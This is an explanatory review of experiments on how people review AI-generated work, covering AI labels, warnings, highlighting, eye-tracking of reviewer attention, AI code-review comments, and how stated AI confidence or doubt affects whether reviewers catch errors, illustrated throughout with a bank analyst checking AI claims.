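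The researchers fitted a model in which evidence for agreeing and disagreeing builds up until one side reaches a limit. The AI label appeared to raise the limits without changing how quickly evidence built up. Higher limits on both sides differ from a change in the flagging threshold because they make people slower both to flag and to approve, and usually somewhat more accurate. Support for this explanation was weaker in the second experiment. The label's clearest effect on agreement there was that people accepted correct advice slightly less often when an X-ray showed no fracture (88% of the time from the AI, compared with 92% from radiologists).

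### Polished drafts and an "Early Draft" label

Reviewers also infer quality from how a document looks. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World (2026)* analysed programmers' online discussions and found that many believe polished AI code gets less attention and that scepticism makes reviews deeper but slower.

In an experiment by Atlassian, a workplace software company, 903 office workers each read a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two planted flaws. It included no plan for getting employees to use a new self-help site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the fall in requests. One group read rough notes, another read an AI-polished version, and a third read the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

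Atlassian reports that readers of the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely to flag one flaw and 15% less likely to flag the other than readers of the rough notes. These are relative figures, and the company does not give the underlying catch rates, so a 22% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 39% or from 10% to about 8%. Readers also spent 62% more time on the polished version, so they were not simply skimming it. Polishing changed the wording and formatting, which may have made the flaws harder to see regardless of what readers thought of the author's effort.

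The article says the label "almost entirely negates" the effect of AI polish. With the label, the share of people who thought the draft was highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%, and willingness to criticise returned to the level for the rough notes. But Atlassian published no figures on how many people in this group found the flaws, so the label may have made reviewers readier to comment without helping them find anything. The request for feedback alone could also have made them readier to comment. The study did not measure false alarms. The missing figures also matter because Atlassian sells workplace software and has some interest in finding that a simple label makes AI-polished documents safe to circulate.

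Atlassian found that polish had little effect on managers and people over 45. Goulas and colleagues found a clear effect of the AI label on teachers under 51 but not on older ones. However, the confidence intervals for the teachers' age groups overlapped, and Atlassian reports no test of whether its groups differed, so neither result is a good reason to give all the reviewing to older staff.

### "80% correct" and "20% wrong"

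Attribute framing means describing one feature of a thing in equivalent positive or negative terms. Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, tested it in a simulated hiring task with about 750 participants, who decided whether to interview job candidates after seeing their grades, experience and an AI prediction from a simple statistical model. One group saw predictions as a "probability of success", another as a "probability of failure", and a third saw both. The wording had no significant effect on how often participants agreed with the AI.

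This result is weaker evidence against a framing effect than it seems. Only 360 participants passed both attention checks, although the result was the same for them, and the study did not check whether anyone found the wording positive or negative. A bigger problem is that the study's outcome was the rate of agreement with the AI. If the positive wording made every candidate look slightly better, people would invite more of the candidates the AI favoured, which raises agreement, and more of those it did not favour, which lowers it. These changes could cancel out, leaving the agreement rate the same even though the wording had influenced many decisions.

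*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) varied the framing of an AI system's overall accuracy instead of its individual predictions. Participants classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased according to which of two colours filled more of the picture. An AI advised them on 60 pictures and was wrong on 10, all with the same 40/60 mix of colours. Of the 175 students in the first experiment, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest received no figure.

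Students accepted the wrong advice 13% of the time after reading "20% wrong", 20% after "80% correct" and 29% without a figure. The difference between the two wordings was not significant, although the paper concludes that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. The "20% wrong" group did clearly better than the group without a figure only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. Vicente and Matute also cite experiments by Kim and Song, in which people were less likely to accept an AI's advice with either wording than without a performance figure. Giving reviewers an error rate may therefore matter more than how it is worded.

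Knowing the error rate may not be enough to stop reviewers from following wrong advice, either. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been wrong, students who had been given no figure for this answered most accurately, with an average of 22% against a true rate of 17%. But they had also followed its wrong advice most often.

### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

In two further experiments, Vicente and Matute replaced the percentages with a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The control groups read only that AI can help reduce human error. This time the AI was always wrong on pictures with a 60/40 mix of colours, so responses to pictures with the reverse mix roughly measure how often people rejected correct advice.

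| Experiment | Message | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected correct advice on the reverse mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 87% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 80% | 6% |
| 1 | No figure | 71% | 5% |
| 2 | General warning | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | No warning | about 70% | 6% |
| 3 | General warning | 68% | 5% |
| 3 | No warning | 65% | 3% |

In the second experiment, the warning seems to have helped people reject wrong advice without making them reject more correct advice. That looks like a gain in sensitivity, with d′ rising from about 2.1 to 2.5. In the third experiment, the same warning had no significant effect while the AI was giving advice, and the estimated d′ was slightly lower with the warning. These calculations use group averages, and the two colour mixes may not have been equally difficult, so small differences in d′ mean little.

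In the third experiment, a group that worked without AI advice misclassified only 4% of the pictures on which the AI was wrong, while people who had the AI's advice and a warning misclassified 32%. The warning thus did very little to reduce the harm from the wrong advice, even though people could see everything they needed to reject it.

Vicente and Matute then switched the AI off and asked people to classify more pictures alone. On the type of picture the AI had got wrong, the error rates were 24% for people who had used the AI without a warning, 15% for those who had used it with one, and 6% for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the tendency to copy the AI's mistakes, because only the group without a warning did significantly worse than the people who had never used the AI. But testing whether the warning worked requires comparing the groups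 with and without it, and those two groups did not differ significantly.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

There is a simple reason to expect most general labels and warnings to change only the flagging threshold. The odds that a claim is wrong can be written as:

odds after checking = odds before checking × strength of the evidence

A notice that applies equally to every claim in a report raises the analyst's initial odds that each claim is wrong by the same factor. She still doubts the same claim most, so if she evaluates the evidence as before, she is no better at telling wrong claims from correct ones.

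It can still be right for her to flag more. Suppose she believes that 2% of claims are wrong and then learns that the true figure is 10%. The odds that any given claim is wrong rise from 1:49 to 1:9. If her sensitivity is 1.8 and a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the formula from Peh and colleagues implies that her ideal catch rate rises from about 51% to 83%, and her ideal false-alarm rate from about 4% to 20%. The bank may be better off with this change, but an exaggerated warning would make her waste time on correct claims.

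A label can improve discrimination if it differs between claims and correlates with which ones are wrong. If the bank mixed human-written claims, 2% of them wrong, with AI-written claims, 10% of them wrong, labels would help the analyst decide which claims to doubt, but not which of the AI-written ones. A confidence level for each claim could help her with that if it was lower for the wrong ones.

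A warning can also improve discrimination if it leads reviewers to check more or better evidence, but it cannot give them knowledge they lack. Improvement is most likely when the evidence is easy to access and reviewers know how to use it, as in Vicente and Matute's task, though even there the benefit was inconsistent.

The bank could use a more specific warning, such as "This system sometimes reports a division's growth as the group's. Check the line for group revenue." This gives the analyst a reason to check the evidence that would expose the wrong 12%, whereas "AI can make mistakes" might only make her uneasy. But a specific warning is also a form of scope framing and could draw her attention away from the auditor's note. The bank would need to compare the specific warning with the general one and with no warning, using several kinds of planted error.

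The bank should repeat the test after a few months of use, because its analysts would see the disclaimer every day. *To Rely or Not to Rely? (2024)*, which tested a fixed disclaimer on every piece of AI advice, suggests that disclaimers may work best for new users and short interactions.

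## Finding out where reviewers look

An analyst with good reason to doubt a report can still miss an error, either because she never reaches the passage that would expose it or because she reads the passage and doesn't notice the problem. The catch rate is the same in both cases, so researchers also record where reviewers look, how long they stay there and what they comment on.

### Measures of attention

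Most review software already records the time spent on each item, but a long review isn't necessarily a careful one. In an experiment in late 2024, Meta showed its code reviewers AI-written patches that responded to their own comments, and reviews took longer. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) cites feedback from engineers which suggests that reviewers felt they had to check the patches as well as the original code. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the patches so that reviewers could open them only if interested, so the extra time had apparently been spent on the patches rather than the code under review.

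Reviewers' comments show which lines or passages they had something to say about, but a reviewer may read every line without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses comments to track attention in open-source AI projects. Human comments per thousand changed lines fell for every type of code change, which the paper treats as a sign of reduced attention. But the rate would also fall if the code had fewer faults or if AI reviewers had already raised the obvious points.

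Eye trackers come closer to measuring attention. They record fixations, in which the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between fixations. *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, the eye-tracking study of code review, counts a pause as a fixation if it lasts more than 200 milliseconds. The total fixation time on a passage shows how long someone spent looking at it. Short saccades suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. Researchers who study medical images also measure how soon the eye first lands on an abnormality and how much of the image the gaze covers.

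Asking reviewers where they looked is a poor way to find out, because people remember little about which areas they have already searched. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reviews the earlier work on this.

The bank could learn a good deal without an eye tracker. The software can log whether the bank's analyst opened the page of the accounts that gives group revenue, and how long she stayed there. For the claim that revenue grew by 12%, whether she opened that page matters most.

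### Errors never looked at and errors not recognised

Radiology has the best-developed method for classifying misses. Kundel and Nodine recorded radiologists' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for nodules, and divided the missed nodules into three groups. In a search error, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In a recognition error, she looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds. In a decision error, she looked at it for longer but still did not report it. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. Making those radiologists look everywhere would therefore have addressed less than a third of their misses.

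The proportions depend on the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* describes a study of three-dimensional colon scans with hardly any search errors, and a study of breast scans in which missed calcium deposits were split evenly between search and recognition errors. The 600-millisecond cut-off is also questionable. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single cut-off may put misses in the wrong group. A cut-off for nodules also may not work for sentences.

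A long look can be a sign that a reviewer has missed an error. *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning* cites a finding that radiologists look longer at places where they miss an abnormality than at places where they correctly find one. They seem to notice something, hesitate and then dismiss it. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that radiologists' performance improved by 16% when they read an image again with feedback based on where their gaze had lingered. The bank could similarly ask its analyst to recheck the claims she approved only after a long delay.

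It could also sort the errors its analysts miss. After a test with planted errors, it would show each analyst the claims she missed beside the relevant passage of the accounts, then compare her answers with the page log.

| Page log | Her answer when she sees the passage | Likely failure | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never opened the page | "That's wrong" | Search | Assign her the page, or change the order of the claims |
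| She opened it briefly | "That's wrong" | Recognition | Ask her to copy out the figure that the claim depends on |
| She stayed on it, then approved | "I saw that, but it seemed too minor" | Decision | Tell her what counts as an error and what a miss costs |
| Any of these | "It looks right to me" | Knowledge | Train her, or give the claim to a specialist |

The bank should mix some correct claims into this exercise, because an analyst who knows that every claim on the list is wrong will spot the errors more easily than during the review.

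### Starting from an AI's comments

An AI system that reviews work before a person does can affect where that person searches. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 developers with professional experience. The developers reviewed Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 issues across the 12 programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and faulty logic.

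The analysis covered 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, developers worked from scratch. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. The third imitated a perfect tool. The researchers wrote a review that identified every planted issue, had ChatGPT reword it, and told developers that it was automated.

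| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | "Perfect" review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average number of issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average number kept from the review supplied | none supplied | 7.1 of 8.8 | 4.0 of 4.0 |
| Planted issues reported | median 50% | median 50% | usually 100% |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
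| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. There is no sign that an AI review saved time, even when every comment about a planted issue was right, because developers still had to read the comments and check them against the code.

Tufano and colleagues conclude from the line counts that developers concentrated on the places the AI had pointed out. As a group, developers given the GPT-4 review covered 23% fewer distinct lines than those who worked from scratch, but individually they did not comment on significantly fewer lines. The group total was lower because more of them commented on the same lines. The design guaranteed some of this overlap, because everyone given a GPT-4 review of the same program received the same comments. Two developers who kept the same comment would count as covering the same line,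 no matter how widely each had searched.

The overlap is still a practical problem, because a second reviewer adds less if both build on the same list.

The results for planted issues are harder to interpret. Without any help, developers reported a median of 50% of these issues. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% on average, so developers who kept all of those and found half of the remaining 58% would have reported about 71%. The median for developers given the reviews was also 50%. The researchers take this as evidence that the AI's comments biased developers, who found hardly any further planted issues themselves.

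That may be right, but the AI might also have found mainly the issues that people find anyway. If the 42% it found all fell within the half that developers catch unaided, developers could have searched exactly as they would have without it and still found 50%. A better test would compare how often developers found the issues GPT-4 missed, with and without its review. A lower catch rate with the review would show that the AI's comments had weakened the search.

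The study was also small. If the unaided catch rate is 50%, the paper's regression is compatible with a catch rate from about 33% to 66% for developers who had the GPT-4 review.

Those developers did report more issues in total, but the additions tended to be minor. Two outside developers rated issues from 1 to 3, and the planted issues averaged 2.2, while the others GPT-4 had raised averaged 1.6. The final reviews were also longer, averaging 28 sentences compared with 16, so the programs' authors would have had more to read for no gain in the number of serious problems found.

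GPT-4 is an old model, so its 42% can't be used to estimate how many issues a current one would find. The finding about human search still applies, though. People who receive a list of problems tend to build on it and may not look much further. A better AI reviewer would leave fewer errors off the list, but only a person's own search could catch the ones it missed.

Earlier comments do not always narrow a search. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code, some with existing review comments on the screen. The comments helped reviewers find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. A comment about one missing check may remind a reviewer to look for others, much as an instruction to look for security problems did in the experiment by Braz and colleagues.

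### Labels and boxes that hold the gaze

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 32 software practitioners each reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines. The files contained seven passages that were labeled "AI-generated" for some participants and not for others. People had written the original code for all seven before AI coding assistants were common, so only the label varied.

Participants looked longer at a passage when it had the label. For a six-line passage with nested conditions, the label increased the typical viewing time from about 15 seconds to about 20. For a 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. It made no meaningful difference for very short passages. Saccade lengths did not change, and the researchers conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

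Their measure of thoroughness is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word. Someone who read a labelled passage twice at her usual pace would have a longer total fixation time but the same saccade lengths, and most people would call that more thorough. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they had used the prompt in their review. Some moved back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. Part of the extra time may therefore come from comparing the two, which a plain "AI-generated" label would not allow.

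The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure whether participants found them, so the longer looks are not proof of better review. Participants could have been checking carefully, or hesitating the way radiologists do before dismissing a nodule.

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, studied a stronger cue, boxes like those that computer-aided detection (CAD) systems draw around suspicious areas of chest X-rays. Three radiologists read 180 X-rays with simulated AI boxes, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. When a box correctly marked a nodule or mass, their eyes reached it 1.3 seconds sooner and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole X-ray, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

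Boxes did not narrow the search in these cases, but three readers are too few to generalise from. The session with boxes always came first, so the radiologists may have read faster the second time because they were used to the task. A mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that AI support made readers look longer at the lesions but at less of the breast overall, and their accuracy improved.

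### What happens to errors without a mark

The gaze results from the X-ray study cover only lesions with a correct box. Another 24 X-rays had a lesion that the simulated AI had not marked, and half of these had a misleading box elsewhere. The paper gives the results for the 12 without a misleading box, and readers can calculate the results for the other 12 from each radiologist's overall score.

| Unmarked lesions found, out of 24 | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
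|---|---|---|---|
| With boxes on the X-rays | 17 | 2 | 13 |
| Without boxes | 14 | 16 | 11 |

Two of the radiologists did slightly better in the session with boxes. The other found only 2 unmarked lesions in that session, compared with 16 in the session without boxes. This radiologist also reported a lesion in 10 of the 12 healthy X-rays that had a false box, and seems to have nearly always taken a box to mean a lesion and no box to mean no lesion.

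With the boxes, Radiologist 2 almost stopped catching the lesions that the AI missed, which is the main reason to have a person check the AI. The overall scores don't show this. Radiologist 2 found 81% of all lesions with the boxes and 79% without them, and correctly cleared 82% of the healthy X-rays with the boxes and 63% without them, so a hospital that looked only at those totals would conclude that the boxes had helped. An organisation that tests highlighting should therefore plant errors both inside and outside the highlights, and report a separate catch rate for each, reviewer by reviewer.

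A field experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture came close to doing this with text. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI-written content. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that the participants were 140 Accenture research professionals. They wrote two executive summaries of company profiles, using as much of ChatGPT's text as they liked.

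One group saw the text without highlighting. A second group saw orange highlights on statements that might be untrue and a list in blue, below the text, of material that ChatGPT had left out. A third group saw both, plus purple highlights on text that matched the prompt and outside sources. The highlights came partly from people and partly from algorithms, so they may have been better than a fully automatic tool could have produced at the time.

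According to MIT Sloan Management Review, people without highlights missed 31% more errors in the first task and 10% more in the second than people who had them. Those without highlights detected 17% of the omissions, compared with 54% for the group with orange and blue highlights and 48% for the group with all three colours. The three-colour group took 43% longer than the group without highlights on the first task and 61% longer on the second. The two-colour group did not take significantly longer.

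Even with the blue list, people missed about half of the omissions. Showing reviewers where a problem is means they don't have to search for it, but they still have to recognise that it matters and decide to act.

The researchers also planted some errors without highlighting them, to check how attentive people were. The article does not give a separate catch rate for these errors, so readers cannot tell whether the highlights made people more careful throughout or drew their attention away from everything else. This will matter more if review tools start to mark risk line by line, as Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) propose in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*. The 43 practitioners who rated that design mostly liked it, but the study did not test whether it helped them find errors.

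Like a narrow scope, highlights can be worthwhile even if they lead reviewers to miss more errors elsewhere. If they raised the bank's catch rate from 50% to 90% for highlighted errors and lowered it from 50% to 30% for the rest, the overall catch rate would rise as long as the tool highlighted more than a third of the errors.

Reviewers may miss unmarked errors because the marks hold their attention, or because they stop searching once they have dealt with the marks. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) supports the second explanation. If that explanation is correct, reviewers need a reason to keep searching after the last mark.

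### Showing the AI's comments after a first pass

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code before they see an automated review. Their experiment did not test this order, but Kunar (2022) tested something very similar in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Some participants searched images with the computer's marks already on them, and others searched before seeing the marks. Those who searched first missed fewer targets overall without raising more false alarms, which suggests better sensitivity rather than a lower flagging threshold.

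Letting reviewers choose whether to see delayed comments works less well. In another of Kunar's experiments, participants could choose to display the marks, but few did. Delayed comments should therefore appear automatically once the reviewer submits her first pass.

Some software teams do the opposite. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written code, 9% of respondents described using AI to support their reviews, for example by having it check the code first. One said the AI caught the most common issues, so people could concentrate on design and architecture. The two approaches are compatible if the AI's comments go to the programmer who wrote the code, who fixes the problems before a person reviews it. The reviewer then gets cleaner code and doesn't start from the AI's list, unless its comments are still on the screen.

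As with judging a claim before seeing the AI's answer, the main drawback is the extra time, and Tufano and colleagues accept that their recommendation would not make reviews faster. But the bank would have a record of what the reviewer found before and after the AI's comments appeared, and could use it to see how much she and the AI each added to the other's work.

### Assigning unmarked passages and changing the order

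A quicker remedy is to leave the highlights on but have the reviewer check some claims outside them. If the tool highlights 8 of the 30 claims in a loan report, the software could pick 4 of the other 22 at random and ask the analyst for the page and line that support each one. This would add about eight minutes at her usual pace. It would also show how many errors the tool fails to highlight. If analysts find errors in 2% of the randomly chosen claims, reports contain at least 0.4 such errors on average.

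There is little direct evidence for this remedy. The closest comes from *Errors in visual search*, which describes experiments where researchers highlighted the position of every item in a cluttered display, target or not. The highlights drew people's attention to areas they had overlooked, and they missed fewer targets without becoming much slower. Highlighting every sentence of a report would achieve nothing, so the nearest equivalent for text is probably a screen that makes the analyst deal with each claim in turn.

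Changing the order of items takes almost no effort. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 people reviewed a code change that affected several files. They were more likely to find a bug if its file came early. A bank that always puts the figures first and the auditor's notes last may therefore unintentionally influence which errors its analysts miss.

With a single reviewer, changing the reading order mostly moves the misses elsewhere, so the claims that would do the most damage if wrong should come first. With two reviewers, using different orders can also reduce the total number of misses. Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of the errors in the half of the report she reads first and 40% in the other half, and that their misses are otherwise independent. If both start at the beginning, together they will catch 91% of the errors in the first half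 and 64% in the second, or about 78% overall. If one of them starts with the second half, they will catch 82% in each.

These remedies can most clearly reduce search errors, so before paying for a second pass on every report, the bank should find out how many of its misses are search errors. If its analysts usually open the right page but still approve the wrong claim, sending them to more pages will mainly take up their time.

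## Handling the AI's confidence and the reviewer's own

An analyst who cannot look up every claim the AI makes has to choose which ones to check. A "high confidence" tag can guide her only if claims with the tag are correct more often than claims without it. Her choice also depends on how confident she is in her own judgment.

### What "90% sure" should mean

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 90% of the claims it marks "90% sure" should be correct. Suppose the bank's accountants check 200 old AI claims about why companies' profits changed, a subject the AI does badly on.

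| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |

The AI is overconfident by 20 points at both levels, which can change whether the analyst checks a claim. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always finds the error, and a missed error loses the bank the equivalent of 15 minutes' work. A check is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 2 ÷ 15, or about 13%. If the analyst accepts the AI's "90% sure", she puts the chance at 10% and skips the claim, but the true chance is 30%. Skipping all 100 of these claims would save her 200 minutes, but she would miss about 30 errors and lose the bank the equivalent of 450 minutes' work.

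Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use two measures of confidence that are easy to confuse. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. It is 0.20 in the table. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones and 1 if it separates them perfectly. The AUC in the table is 0.65 if ties count as half.

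The bank could fix the overconfidence by relabelling the two levels "70%" and "40%". This would reduce the calibration error to zero, but the AUC would still be 0.65. A system that marked every claim "55% sure" would also be perfectly calibrated, because 110 of the 200 claims are right, but it wouldn't help the analyst tell which claims to doubt. Calibration helps her decide whether a claim is worth two minutes of checking, and a high AUC helps her spend that time on the claims that are wrong.

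Current models vary in both calibration and ranking. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 frontier models how confident they were in their answers and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that language models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make their calibration worse. But in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), where models had to identify who wrote a text, Claude models were underconfident and DeepSeek was overconfident. On ranking, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry, and the estimates had an AUC of 0.71 against its actual results.

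The bank therefore has to measure its own system's accuracy on its own kind of claim, and again after an update. Even 100 claims at one confidence level give only a rough estimate. If 70 are right, the true share could be from about 60% to 78%.

### Two kinds of confidence

Stated confidence is the AI's reported certainty in its claim, and self-confidence is the reviewer's certainty in her own judgement. Suppose the AI reports 90% confidence that revenue grew by 12%, while the reviewer, after a quick look at the accounts, is 80% sure that it grew by 7%. If she accepts whichever estimate has the higher confidence, she approves the claim without looking again. If she knows that the AI's claims are correct only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, she trusts her own estimate and flags the claim.

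She should check in both cases. Suppose one of the two figures is right and she and the AI make mistakes independently. If the AI's 90% is accurate, the odds favour its figure by 9 to 4, so there is a 31% chance that the claim is wrong. If the AI is right only 70% of the time when it states 90%, that chance is 63%. Both are far above the 13% at which a check becomes worthwhile. A disagreement between two confident parties is one of the best signs that a claim needs checking, and a reviewer who settles it by comparing confidence ignores that sign.

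### People follow the label

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested the effect of misleading AI confidence. They gave 184 participants 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered each one alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with a note that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own.

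The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. On eight puzzles its confidence matched its correctness, meaning it was highly confident when right or slightly confident when wrong. On seven this pattern was reversed, and on the other five the AI was moderately confident. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles and by 2 points on the reversed ones.

Fregosi and colleagues report the mistakes as odds, which correspond roughly to these shares:

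| AI's confidence | Right at first, AI wrong: ended up wrong | Wrong at first, AI right: stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 35% |
| Moderate | 5% | 60% |
| Low | 10% | 85% |

The AI's high confidence led people to give up right answers, and its low confidence led them to turn down good advice. The second effect was much larger, so an AI that shows too little confidence could make a bank's analysts waste a lot of time on false alarms.

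The paper's whole pattern of results could arise if participants took every confidence label at face value. The paper suggests that they may have sensed when the AI's confidence did not fit its answers, but in that case they should have rejected confident wrong answers more often. The paper's figures for wrong answers with badly fitting confidence and wrong answers with high confidence are identical because the two categories are the same.

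All participants saw the same advice on the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the differences in the table may come from the puzzles. That could be why moderate confidence led to fewer harmful changes than low confidence did.

Fregosi and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which an AI that overstated its confidence sometimes made people more accurate. This can happen when people give good advice too little weight. Overstating confidence would be a poor policy for an office whose reviewers are there to catch the AI's mistakes, because wrong outputs would show the same high confidence as correct ones and be harder to spot.

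### Learning to correct a misleading signal

Reviewers who work with the same system for months might learn that when it reports 90% confidence, it is right 70% of the time. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots for a second, then saw which colour the AI said had the most dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help participants judge its answer.

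The AI was right half the time in all four groups, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. The groups differed in the pattern of the AI's confidence figures.

| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: higher when wrong | 42% | 69% |

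People who had the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. The reversed signal was much harder, and 44% of participants who had it were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15% in the other groups.

Li and Steyvers describe what people learn with an equation:

log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence

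Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly she responds to differences in its confidence. For the bank's AI in the first table, a b of −0.69 and a w of 0.7 would turn "90%" into 70% and "60%" into 40%. After each round, the model takes the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong), subtracts the probability the person had expected, and moves b and w by a fraction of the difference. For someone who expects a "90%" answer to be right with probability 0.9, the difference is 0.1 when it is right and −0.9 when it is wrong, so confident mistakes change b and w the most. The fitted model implies that people began by trusting the AI more than its stated confidence warranted, treating a stated 50% as about 65%.

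This is encouraging, but the task made learning unusually easy. Participants saw about 25 wrong answers in nine minutes and were told about every one. If 10% of the bank's claims were wrong, an analyst would have to review 250 claims to see as many errors, which would take more than eight hours at her usual pace. Someone would also have to tell her whether each claim was correct, which rarely happens in ordinary review.

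Feedback on planted errors could fill the gap, if the bank chooses their confidence tags carefully. If it plants errors by changing the figures in correct claims marked "95% sure" and leaves the tags in place, its analysts will see many very confident errors. They will learn to disregard high confidence, even if the real system is seldom wrong on claims marked 95%. Planted errors should have the same mix of confidence levels as the system's natural errors.

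### "I'm not sure, but…"

Many AI systems express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, which they could research however they liked. Most participants also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, collected in July 2023. Because the researchers chose the questions so that four of the eight answers were wrong, the error rate does not describe any current model. Half the answers shown to one group began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", and half of those shown to another began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but".

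| What participants saw | Right when the AI was wrong | Right when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no expression of doubt | 33% | 89% |
| Half with impersonal doubt | 40% | 89% |
| Half with first-person doubt | 48% | 90% |
| No AI | 65% | 78% |

First-person doubt raised overall accuracy from 64% to 73%. The signal-detection measure d′ rose from about 0.8 to 1.2, so reviewers seem to have become better at telling correct AI outputs from incorrect ones, not just more willing to reject them.

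The software chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the phrase contained no information about which answers were wrong. Surprisingly, it still helped, probably because it prompted people to look for evidence that was available to them. In the first-person group, people said they had used their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the rest. An analyst with no accounts to consult would not get this benefit from a randomly placed "I'm not sure".

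Kim and colleagues conclude that expressing the AI's doubt in the first person works better than expressing it impersonally. Only the first-person group was significantly more accurate than the group that saw no expressions of doubt, but the first-person and impersonal groups did not differ significantly from each other. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw first-person doubt still answered correctly less often than people who had never seen the AI.

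### Long explanations

Steyvers and colleagues studied people who had little except the AI's own words to help them judge its answers. Each of the 301 participants read 40 answers to general-knowledge or exam questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all from before 2025.

The researchers had access to the models' internal probabilities, which distinguished correct from incorrect answers with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations left out information the models had about which answers were likely to be wrong.

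In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the answer sounded and how long its explanation was. People's estimates followed the wording closely, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". People also trusted answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than those with short ones, and trusted bare answers least. But the long explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers.

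Steyvers and colleagues then selected the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In these, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Software could therefore choose the wording to fit the probability. The study only simulated this by discarding the judgements that did not match, so no participant worked with a system whose wording always matched its probability.

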